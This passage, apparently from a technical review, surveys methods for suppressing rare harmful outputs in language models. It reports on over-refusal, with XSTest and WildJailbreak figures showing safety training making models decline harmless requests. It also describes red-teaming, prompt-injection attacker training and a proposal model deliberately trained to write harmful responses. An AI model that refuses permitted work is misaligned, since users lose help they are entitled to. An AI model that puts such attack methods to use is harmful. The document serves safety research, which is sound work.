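A less safe model can also write the negative examples. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) notes that developers usually have versions of a model with less safety training, in which its rare harmful behaviours are common. The paper's example is a copy of Qwen3-4B without the internal direction that produces refusals. Such a model readily produces the kinds of harmful text that safety training suppressed, but it may word them in ways the safer model never would, and it won't show any failures that the safety training introduced.

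Goodfire's method, model diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. At each step it computes the logits of the model before and after some training, and samples from

z_amplified = z_after + λ (z_after − z_before)

where λ sets the strength. After the softmax, each token's probability is proportional to p_after × (p_after / p_before)^λ. With λ = 1, a token that training made ten times likelier gets another factor of ten before the probabilities are rescaled.

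Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asked the model an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. One response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with λ = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30, so a developer could collect 100 harmful responses from about 3,000 samples instead of a million. In another test, a small model that was 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run gave no hurtful replies to a certain request in 50,000 attempts. The amplified version gave one in every 25 attempts. By the end of the run, the ordinary model gave one in every 100.

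Some of the harmful responses in the marriage test may be labelling errors. A model judged them, and one example Goodfire displays as harmful advises the user to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving. At a rate of one in 10,000, a few errors could make up much of the total.

Amplification reveals what a training run changed, so it has little effect on failures that the model had both before and after training. Developers can also apply it in reverse to a safety fine-tune. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary samples typically contained no failures, but after a strong reversal of the fine-tune, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. This worked less well for longer pieces of code that could fail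 in several ways, because the amplified model didn't always reproduce every kind of failure. Training on its output could therefore leave some kinds untouched. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on Anthropic's use of the technique in the company's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Adversarial training at Redwood Research

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails, trains on them and then searches again. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system had to continue fan fiction without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected sentences that seemed to introduce an injury. The researchers trained only the classifier against failures, so the language model still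 wrote injuries as often as before.

The first classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. The researchers then replaced some of these with about 18,900 adversarial snippets over three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would overlook. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those descriptions. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested substitutes.

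After adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The classifier did not measurably improve on ordinary text. In a test set of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test couldn't have detected even a halving of that rate.

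The miss rate was low in large part because the threshold was strict. The classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which discarded a quarter of the harmless text. That loss was acceptable because the writing model generated another sentence after each rejection, and human raters judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones. The same threshold would work poorly for labeling training data, because only about 9% of the snippets it rejected in the test set contained injuries, even though injuries were relatively common there, at one snippet in 41.

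The researchers later concluded that the project fell well short of its goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. One of them took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The researchers partly blamed their instructions, which told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible and so encouraged vague injuries instead of blatant ones. They also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the adversarial examples, and they thought more frequent retraining might have forced contractors to find new kinds of failure. They didn't treat the result as proof that the approach can't work, because the classifier was small and had not even learned its adversarial examples well.

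### Training an attacker and a defender together

Recent methods retrain continually by replacing the contractors with a second model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender at the same time so that each adapts to the other's current abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a version called AdvGRPO that alternates between training the two models every ten steps. The attacker earns a reward when GPT-4.1 judges the defender's answer harmful. The defender earns a reward for safe answers to attacks and helpful answers to harmless requests.

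The table compares these methods and an earlier one, Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. The defender started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every case. The figures are the percentages of prompts that produced harmful responses in four safety tests.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
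| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

AdvGame produced the safest defender overall. Within AdvGRPO, the larger attacker gave better results than the smaller one. Training the attacker alone first also reduced the average harmful rate on WildJailbreak from 32.1% to 21.8%, although results varied so much between the three runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

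If the attacker is weak, harmful responses are still rare. The model learns nothing from comparing the responses in a GRPO group if they are all safe. When each response has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight will include a harmful one. A good attacker chooses prompts that often produce both safe and harmful responses.

AdvGRPO's attacker also settled on a narrow set of approaches during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is why their defender did relatively poorly on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ in style from the attacker's. Two techniques for keeping token choices varied didn't solve the problem, because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy.

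In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the main reinforcement learning stage of its recent models, then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. To test generalisation, the researchers trained on the weaker half of the attacks and held back the stronger half, along with some datasets and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. The researchers also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often ended up using one kind of attack, and that training it against many defenders made its attacks more varied.

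Both studies measure resistance to deliberate attack. Even AdvGame's 1.2% is thousands of times higher than one in a million, and a lower rate under attack doesn't show how often the model produces harm in ordinary conversations. Redwood's classifier, for example, became harder to attack without any detectable change in its ordinary failure rate.

### Examples from the current model or from a fixed set

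Negative examples can come from a fixed dataset or be freshly sampled from the current model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) compares the two in a series of increasingly realistic tasks. In one task, the best responses were very short, which the reference model rarely produced, and training on fresh samples worked better and faster than training on older ones. In another, the best responses were of average length, which the model already tended to produce, and fresh samples made little difference. Lowering the probability of bad responses helped in much the same circumstances as fresh samples, and combining the two helped more than either alone. Fresh samples also gave better results on AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model that imitates human preferences.

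A safety-trained model already favours harmless responses on most prompts. The results of Tajwar and colleagues suggest that on-policy training would add little on those prompts and would help most with confident errors, where the model is unlikely to produce the good response. But they measured average reward, which hardly changes when a rare harm disappears.

The main weakness of a fixed set for rare harm is that it covers only some of the failures. Suppose a model's harm rate is 10⁻⁴ and the set represents the kinds of failure that make up 60% of that harm. Training until those failures vanish still leaves a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, unless the model generalises to the others. Further training on the set would only push down responses that are already unlikely, causing the squeezing described earlier. Fresh samples would contain the remaining failures, but collecting 100 failures would now take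 2.5 million responses instead of one million. Zhao and colleagues address this growing scarcity by training a separate sampler to find harmful outputs.

Later tests also suggest that negative examples work better when they change with the model. In limited testing, Zhao and colleagues got worse results when they chose harmful outputs using the original model's probabilities instead of the current model's. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when trained against attackers that kept learning than against frozen ones.

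Training can still reuse some old samples. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO, a common policy gradient method, could make eight updates on each batch with little loss of performance. PPO ignores responses whose probability has changed too much since the model sampled them. Simpler methods without this safeguard performed better with a second update but worse with many more. Reuse is valuable when a batch contains only one or two harmful responses, but it can't add kinds of failure that the batch lacks.

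### Giving scarce examples more weight

If a dataset contains 100 harmful examples and 100,000 harmless ones, the harmful ones contribute only about 0.1% of the average loss. Multiplying the loss on each harmful example by 1,000 gives the two groups equal influence. Showing each harmful example 1,000 times has nearly the same effect. Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious snippets up to five times. This seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

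Extra weight doesn't add information. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw², which here gives

(200,000)² / (100 × 1,000² + 100,000) ≈ 400

The weighted average is about as noisy as an average of 400 equally weighted examples, although the dataset contains 100,100. A large model can easily memorise 100 harmful examples, and doing so lowers the weighted loss even if the model learns nothing about other failures.

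Examples mislabelled as harmful get the same extra weight as truly harmful ones. Suppose a harmless question about drug doses appears 501 times, and one copy is mislabelled as harmful. At w = 1,000, that copy counts for twice as much as the 500 correctly labelled copies together, and a classifier trained to minimise the weighted loss gives the question a 67% chance of being harmful. Weighting can't correct the labels in the opening example either, because each of the 9,999 false alarms gets the same extra weight as each of the 99 real failures.

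Correct labels can also cause trouble. If a certain kind of request is harmful with probability q, the weighted loss teaches the classifier to estimate

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

For q = 0.01, this is about 5% when w = 5 and 91% when w = 1,000. A language model that learns when to refuse from data weighted with w = 1,000 would refuse 91% of such requests, although 99% of them are harmless. Developers can correct a classifier's estimates by dividing its odds by w, but a language model's refusal behavior is harder to adjust because it is spread through the model's parameters.

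### Unseen failures and needless refusals

A few negative examples can change behaviour well beyond those examples. SafeSteer's gains on the two Qwen models came from only 100 harmful requests. Generalisation can also make models less safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a single harmful prompt removed the safety training from a wide range of models. Both results concern refusal, which the models had already learned, so a small adjustment can strengthen or weaken it everywhere. The same adjustment may not prevent failures that don't begin with a harmful request, such as a sudden insult.

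Redwood's classifiers generalised partly across kinds of attack. Training on contractors' unaided examples and on paraphrases made the classifier harder to fool with the rewriting tool, even before it had trained on any of the tool's output. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures came from old weaknesses that adversarial training had not fixed.

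The usual side effect of training on scarce or badly labelled negatives is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest measures this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 95.6% of them before further training, 82.8% after Self-RedTeam, and 81.2% after AdvGame, so AdvGame's strong safety results came with considerably more over-refusal. After AdvGRPO, the model answered 95.6% when trained with the smaller attacker and 93.6% with the larger one.

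Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that their method preserves helpfulness, but the results are less favourable on their other test of harmless requests, from WildJailbreak. The original model answered 99.2% of these requests, while the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8%, the lowest figure for any method. Self-RedTeam, which did badly on XSTest, answered 98.4%. A single test of over-refusal can therefore miss most of the problem, even when the training objective rewards helpfulness.

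The needless refusals that training causes can easily outnumber the harmful responses it prevents. Suppose 1% of all requests resemble the safe prompts in XSTest, and training lowers the share of these that the model answers by 12.8 percentage points, as Self-RedTeam did. The model would then needlessly refuse 1,280 more of every million requests. If it responded harmfully to one in 10,000 requests before training, the training could prevent at most 100 harmful responses per million.

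## How can reinforcement learning suppress an output it almost never samples?

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model produces one during training. As these responses become rarer, further progress slows. The usual objective favours a much safer model, but training may never reach it.

### The best model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

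J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

where r(y) is the reward of response y and both sums run over every possible response. The model that maximises this objective, which is also the starting point for DPO, is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Writing r(y) as β ln( p*(y)/p_ref(y) ) + β ln Z, as in the derivation of DPO, turns the objective into

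J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best possible model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum by setting the objective's derivatives to zero.

Suppose every harmful response scores 5 points below every harmless one, and β = 0.5. The odds of harm are then lower under p* than under the reference model by a factor of exp(5/0.5) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A harm rate of one in a million becomes about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A service that produces 2.5 billion responses a day would go from 2,500 harmful responses a day to about one every nine days. With β = 2, the same reward gap lowers the odds by a factor of only e^2.5, or about 12.

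Zhao and colleagues point out that any model safer than the optimum, p*, must score lower on J, but for a rare harm the unavoidable loss is tiny. If p* has a harm rate of δ, removing the harmful responses and scaling up the others lowers J by −β ln(1 − δ), which is about βδ when δ is small.

Reaching p* also raises the score by only about 0.0000045 points in the example with β = 0.5, so a training run can come that close to the best possible score while its harm rate stays 22,000 times too high.

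### What sampling misses

A policy gradient method trains the model on responses it samples. Suppose a run samples 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts, and one response in a million is harmful. The 1.6 million samples contain 1.6 harmful responses on average, and the chance that they contain none is e^−1.6, or about 0.20. Even a run that samples a harmful response would usually include only one or two of the many forms the harm could take. For some of the requests Angell and colleagues tested, harmful responses appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, far more than a training run draws for one prompt.

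d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, put a bound on the training signal that a rare output can receive. They treat each kind of response as a single option with its own logit. Let p be the probability of the rare option. The advantage A of a sampled response is its reward after the method has subtracted a baseline and done any rescaling, and B is the largest size A can have. If the sample is the rare option, it changes that option's logit by A(1 − p) times the learning rate. Any other sample changes it by −Ap times the learning rate. The average size of the change, per unit of learning rate, is therefore at most

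B × [ p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p ] = 2Bp(1 − p)

With B = 1, the bound is about 0.02 for p = 10⁻² and 0.000002 for p = 10⁻⁶. d'Aliberti and colleagues studied rare correct answers, which reinforcement learning tends to lose, but the proof applies whether the rare option is good or bad.

In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so when the rare option is absent from the group, the small changes of −Ap to its logit cancel and the logit stays the same. The softmax still rescales the option's probability, but in this simplified model the factor is the same for every option missing from the group, whether it is an insult or a polite sentence.

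In a real network, training on one response changes the probabilities of others through the parameters they share, so a model can learn to avoid threats that it never produced in training. The same effect can also make good responses less likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning to solve some mathematics problems made correct solutions to other problems less likely. Average accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 steps the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the original model did. Generalisation may therefore lower the probability of an unsampled harmful response, but the objective does not guarantee it.

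Sampling moderately more responses doesn't help much. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the number of responses per group from 16 to 24, the share of updates that included both correct and incorrect responses rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%. To address this, they stored one example of each correct solution and kept training on it. A developer could store harmful responses in the same way, but gradient ascent on them lacks the stopping point that training toward a stored solution has, where the training weakens as the solution's probability approaches its target.

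### One failure in a group

GRPO penalises a rare failure heavily when it samples one. For rewards of 1 and 0, Deng and colleagues' formula gives a single harmful response among G − 1 harmless ones an advantage of −√(G − 1). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a single correct answer among wrong ones gets a disproportionately large weight.

But at a harm rate of p = 10⁻⁶, only about one in every 15,600 groups of G = 64 responses contains a harmful one. The average push against harm is close to p√(G − 1), since a group has about a Gp chance of containing a harmful response and the update averages over G responses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average push about 7.9 times as strong, but it still shrinks in proportion to p.

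Making the penalty for harm larger doesn't help when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. No member of a group of G numbers can lie more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from their average, so even a response with a reward of −5,000 can't get an advantage below −√(G − 1). If 63 of 64 responses score 1, the remaining response gets the same advantage whether it is a mild insult with a reward of 0 or a recipe for a weapon with a reward of −5,000. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this.

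Even groups with mixed rewards, the only ones that train the model, can miss the harm, because the low rewards may be for ordinary faults. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but misses a rare kind of correct answer. Reversing the roles of correct and incorrect answers, let f be the probability of any low-reward response and τ the probability of the rare harmful kind. The chance is

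(1 − τ)^G − (f − τ)^G − (1 − f)^G

For f = 0.3, τ = 10⁻⁶ and G = 8, this is about 94%. Most groups would train the model, but only against faults such as unclear or incomplete answers.

The method in *F-GRPO* would be counterproductive for suppressing rare harm. It gives less weight to groups with many successes, so that common correct answers don't crowd out rare ones. In its simplest form, it multiplies every advantage in a group by the share of responses that failed. If one response in eight were harmful, and so counted as a failure, this would change its advantage from −2.65 to −0.33.

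### Training a second model to find failures

Zhao and colleagues presented RePULSe, short for "Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences", at NeurIPS in 2025. The method trains a second language model, the proposal, to write bad responses to the same prompts as the main model. The main model learns from its own responses through REINFORCE and also learns to make the proposal's bad responses less likely. Red-teaming, by contrast, mostly searches for prompts that cause failures.

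The method begins with a target distribution that describes which responses the proposal should write:

t(y) = p(y) exp(−κ r(y)) / Z_t

Here p is the current main model, Z_t makes the probabilities add to one, and κ is a positive constant that Zhao and colleagues write as β. The factor exp(−κ r(y)) gives more weight to responses with low rewards, while p(y) gives more weight to responses that the main model might produce. If harmful responses have a total probability of 10⁻⁶ under p and score 5 points below the others, they make up about 2% of the target when κ = 2 and 77% when κ = 3.

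Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that keeps only the responses below a reward threshold, but it generally performed worse. They suspect this is because the proposal learns nothing when none of its samples falls below the threshold. The exponential target always favours the worst of the proposal's samples, so the proposal can progress from slightly rude answers to abusive ones.

The proposal, q, never matches the target exactly, so the method corrects its samples with importance weights. It samples several responses to a prompt from q and gives each the weight

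w(y) = p(y) exp(−κ r(y)) / q(y)

It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt. The table shows an invented example with κ = 2.

| Response | Probability under p | Reward | Probability under q | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 10⁻⁶ | −5 | 0.01 | 0.845 |
| Insult | 10⁻⁵ | −3 | 0.01 | 0.155 |
| Polite answer | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The threat gets most of the weight even though the main model is 10,000 times as likely to write the polite answer. If the threat's probability under p were only 10⁻¹⁰, its weight would fall to about 0.0005, and the insult would get nearly all the rest. So the weights focus training on failures that the main model might still produce.

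### The combined update

Each step of RePULSe moves the main model in the direction

average of (r − b) ∇ log p(y) − α Σ w(y) ∇ log p(y)

The average is over the main model's own responses, and the sum is over the proposal's. The constant α sets the strength of the extra term, which performs gradient ascent on the weighted failures. Zhao and colleagues preferred gradient ascent to the unlikelihood loss because unlikelihood pushes only weakly on rare tokens, but they did not compare the two in experiments.

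The extra term keeps its strength as harm becomes rare, which is easiest to see with the threshold target. Let h be the total probability of responses below the threshold. The average of ∇ log p(y) over the target is then ∇h/h, which equals ∇ ln h. The extra term therefore lowers the logarithm of the harm rate, so cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ counts as much as cutting it from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. An ordinary policy gradient lowers h itself, so the first cut counts only one ten-thousandth as much as the second.

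Zhao and colleagues show that changing the reward would have the same effect on average. With the threshold target, each harmful response would lose α/h points. For α = 0.1 and h = 10⁻⁶, the main model would lose 100,000 points about once in a million samples. The proposal instead applies small penalties frequently.

With the exponential target, the extra term lowers ln Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(−κ r) over the main model's responses. Harmful responses make up most of that average only while they are common enough. If they score 5 points below the others, the threshold is a probability of exp(−5κ), which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for κ = 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for κ = 3. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with κ between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the reward.

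Harmless answers can also lose probability because the final weights for each prompt always add up to one. If the proposal writes only harmless answers to a prompt, training still pushes down the one with the lowest reward. This may be one reason a high α lowered the average reward. The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

An earlier design also used a policy gradient for the extra term, comparing each of the proposal's responses with the average for the target. It failed because nearly all the proposal's responses were bad. Training rewarded those that were bad but not the worst, and the main model soon began to write low-scoring text.

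### Why the proposal must find many kinds of failure

Importance weights can't correct for a kind of failure that the proposal never samples. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal q to minimise KL(t‖q), which becomes large when q gives little probability to something common in the target t. Reinforcement learning more often uses the reverse divergence, KL(q‖t), which can stay low when q covers only some of the outputs common in the target.

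Suppose the target is half insults and half dangerous advice, and the proposal produces insults 99% of the time and dangerous advice 1% of the time. Then KL(t‖q) is 1.61 and KL(q‖t) is 0.64. If the proposal stops producing dangerous advice altogether, KL(t‖q) becomes infinite, but KL(q‖t) rises only to 0.69. Training on KL(q‖t) would therefore do little to teach the proposal to produce dangerous advice. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with GRPO had a similar weakness, settling on a narrow set of approaches.

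The proposal learns from its own samples, giving more probability to those with high importance weights. The simplest version did well in a small test but worse on larger models. When all the proposal's samples for a prompt were identical, this version made that response even more likely, so the proposal could get stuck repeating it. Zhao and colleagues used contrastive twist learning, which subtracts a second term. When all the samples are the same, the two terms cancel and the proposal doesn't change.

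### A test with two-token responses

In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small model, to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and a response counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, most of them swear words. Because the responses were short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one instead of estimating it from samples.

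REINFORCE and PPO lowered this probability quickly at first but made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower final value, with nearly the same average reward. We would expect this pattern from the vanishing signal.

The average reward doesn't measure how repetitive the responses are, though. With no KL penalty, typical responses near the end of RePULSe training included "member member" and "contributor contributor". In a second version with a KL coefficient of 10, the model wrote more varied phrases, such as "world leader" and "college professor". RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of bad output than REINFORCE with a transformed reward, at similar values of reward minus KL penalty.

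### Tests on SmolLM and Llama

The other experiments used two instruction-tuned models and 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and ones meant to provoke harmful responses. A response counted as a failure if its reward fell below a threshold. The researchers read examples and set the thresholds so that most responses below them were egregiously bad.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
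|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Failure threshold | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, and a version of REINFORCE that subtracts a multiple of exp(−κ r) from the reward r to penalize low rewards more heavily. They also tested RePULSe without the separate proposal, drawing the extra samples from the main model, to see whether the benefit comes from the new loss or from the proposal's samples.

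RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, one from each model. To keep the total number of samples equal, the researchers trained it for two passes through the prompts and the other methods for four, so its main model received half as many updates. They ran each method with many combinations of settings and plotted the failure rate against the average of reward minus KL penalty. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the alternatives at low failure rates in the smaller experiment, and it also improved the trade-off in the larger one. Its advantage grew when every method received the same number of updates. The results were similar when the researchers compared methods by conditional value at risk, the average score of the worst responses.

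These failures were much more common than one in a million. To compare the worst responses, the researchers used the worst 0.01% in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger one, choosing these percentages so that the scores would resemble those of the failures. The failure rates were therefore probably close to these percentages. At such rates, the 400,000 samples in a baseline run of the smaller setting would include about 40 failures, and the 320,000 in the larger setting nearly 1,000. The experiments support RePULSe when ordinary reinforcement learning samples a few failures, but they don't test the case where it samples none.

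The KL penalty also limited what the baselines could achieve in the larger setting. With β = 2, a reward gap of 10 points lowers the odds of failure only by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, even under perfect training. RePULSe's extra term can push the failure rate below that limit. In principle, this lowers the average score by only about βδ, so any larger drop must come from imperfect training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated method that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model give a harmful answer when added to a prompt. They added a ten-token string to each of ten prompts and sampled 1,000 responses per prompt. An attack succeeded if any of the 1,000 responses scored below the failure threshold, so an attack would succeed about half the time even if the probability of such a response were only 0.07%. RePULSe seemed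 to lower the success rate, and in the larger setting the benefit appeared at higher values of α. However, with only ten prompts, each one changes the success rate against a model by ten percentage points.

### Limits

The same reward model guided the training and identified the failures in SmolLM and Llama. Both the proposal's search and the final count would miss a harmful response that the reward model scored too highly. The thresholds were strict enough to exclude nonsense and irrelevant answers that aren't harmful, so they also missed some bad responses. A separate judge of harm would have made the results more convincing.

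The strong KL penalties favoured RePULSe because they let every method come close to its best result within a short run, so the baselines gained little from their extra updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat baselines trained for the same two passes, but it fell far behind those trained for four. Zhao and colleagues expect it to outperform these baselines too if training continues long enough, as it did in the two-token test without a penalty. They lacked the resources to check this on the larger models.

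A safer starting model would make the proposal harder to train. The proposal can start as a copy of the main model, and if that model is harmful once in a million responses, so is the copy. Training then has to steer the proposal toward harmful responses using gradual differences in reward, which may not exist for a sudden failure such as a threat in the middle of homework help. Starting the proposal from a version of the model with less safety training might help. Longer responses and weaker penalties could also make it harder for the proposal to keep finding new kinds of failure.

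A successful proposal is a model trained to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it. They add that the method creates few new dangers, because ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed would produce a similar model. A developer who used the method on a frontier model would still have to secure the proposal as carefully as any other dangerous system.

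### Later work

RePULSe appears to have no published replication or direct extension. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studies AI systems that improve the training of other models, still lists optimising against rarely observed failures as future work. Other researchers have used related ideas to include failures in reinforcement learning.

The closest experiment is in *Qwen-Scope*, where Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Qwen models from falling into endless repetition, a failure that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely samples. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find features that become active during repetition. Adding one of these features to the model's activations makes it repeat itself. In each training group, they sampled all but one of the responses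 normally and generated the last with the repetition feature added. If the others succeed, the repetitive response gets GRPO's full penalty of −√(G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group. This happens every time, instead of once in thousands of groups.

They tested this on models with 1.7 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, measuring repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. Repetition fell sharply to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary training reduced it only modestly. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 under ordinary training, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points on an instruction-following test, compared with 0.6 under ordinary training.

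These models are much larger than those in the RePULSe experiments, but repetition is an easier target than harm because a program can detect it and one kind of feature is enough to cause it. The method also has no importance weights, so some of its training may go to responses that the ordinary model would never write. Its developers argue that awkward text does no damage because the model learns only to avoid it. The squeezing effect is a reason to doubt this, since lowering the probability of very unlikely text can still move probability between other responses.

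*Qwen-Scope* also describes a way to suppress a rare failure without sampling it. Some Qwen models occasionally switch to the wrong language. During supervised training, the researchers added a loss on the internal features for the unwanted language whenever the text was in another language. In one test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unwanted Chinese appeared in 0.81% of responses after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.66% after further training with GRPO, and 0.22% with the feature loss. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 0.96%, 0.70% and 0.66%, so the feature loss had almost no advantage over GRPO. The researchers did not use this loss against endless repetition because the repetition features are also active when a user asks the model to repeat something. A feature for violence or poison would pose the same problem because a model needs it to discuss history or medicine.

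How developers create the extra failures also matters. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds failed responses to groups in which every response has succeeded. It compares three ways to create them, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Asking a model to write a complete failed response gave the best average results on eight general tests. All three methods restored differences in reward within the group, so those differences alone don't explain why this one did better.

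*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes failures common by starting responses partway through. Its method, RECAP, is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. For some harmful requests, the researchers insert the beginning of an unsafe line of reasoning written by another model. The model being trained continues from there, and they reward it for reaching a safe answer. For some harmless requests, they insert reasoning that leans toward refusal and reward the model for helping anyway. Training changes only the probabilities of the tokens after the inserted text.

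The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, RECAP improved average safety scores by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, compared with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the inserted reasoning. Helpfulness on harmless requests also improved by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests used no inserted text, so the safety improvement carried over to reasoning the models generated themselves.

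RECAP lowers the chance that a model will finish a harmful response once it has begun one, while RePULSe lowers the probability of the whole response, including its beginning. The two could complement each other, since recovery training such as RECAP does little to prevent an insult in the first sentence.

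## How should training treat harmful outputs the model is confident in?

Some prompts lead a model to respond harmfully almost every time, so sampling during training rarely produces a harmless response to reinforce. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt 99.9% of the time, and the reward is 0 for a harmful response and 1 for a harmless one. The probability that all eight responses in a GRPO group are harmful is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so every advantage is zero when all eight responses are harmful, just as it is when all eight are harmless.

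*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the KL penalty still affects the model because it doesn't depend on the advantages. But the penalty only pulls the model back toward the reference model, which may make the same error.

Uniform groups are common in mathematics training, where a program checks the answers. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each problem. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers from Qwen3.5-9B, and in 69% of the groups the answers were all wrong or all right.

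An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens, because errors cluster on particular problems. In another measurement by Nie and colleagues, 32.5% of answers were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, 56% of pairs of answers to the same problem would have been both right or both wrong. The researchers estimated the real figure at 90%. That may be too high, because their numbers are consistent with estimating each problem's success rate from only two answers. If they did that, 80% of pairs agreed.

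### The vanishing gradient

Larger groups help only a little. With 64 responses to the prompt above, 93.8% of groups would still be entirely harmful. Even with unlimited samples, the average gradient would be small. Let g be the probability of a harmless response. The average reward is then also g, and its gradient is

∇g = g × (average of ∇ log p(y) over the harmless responses)

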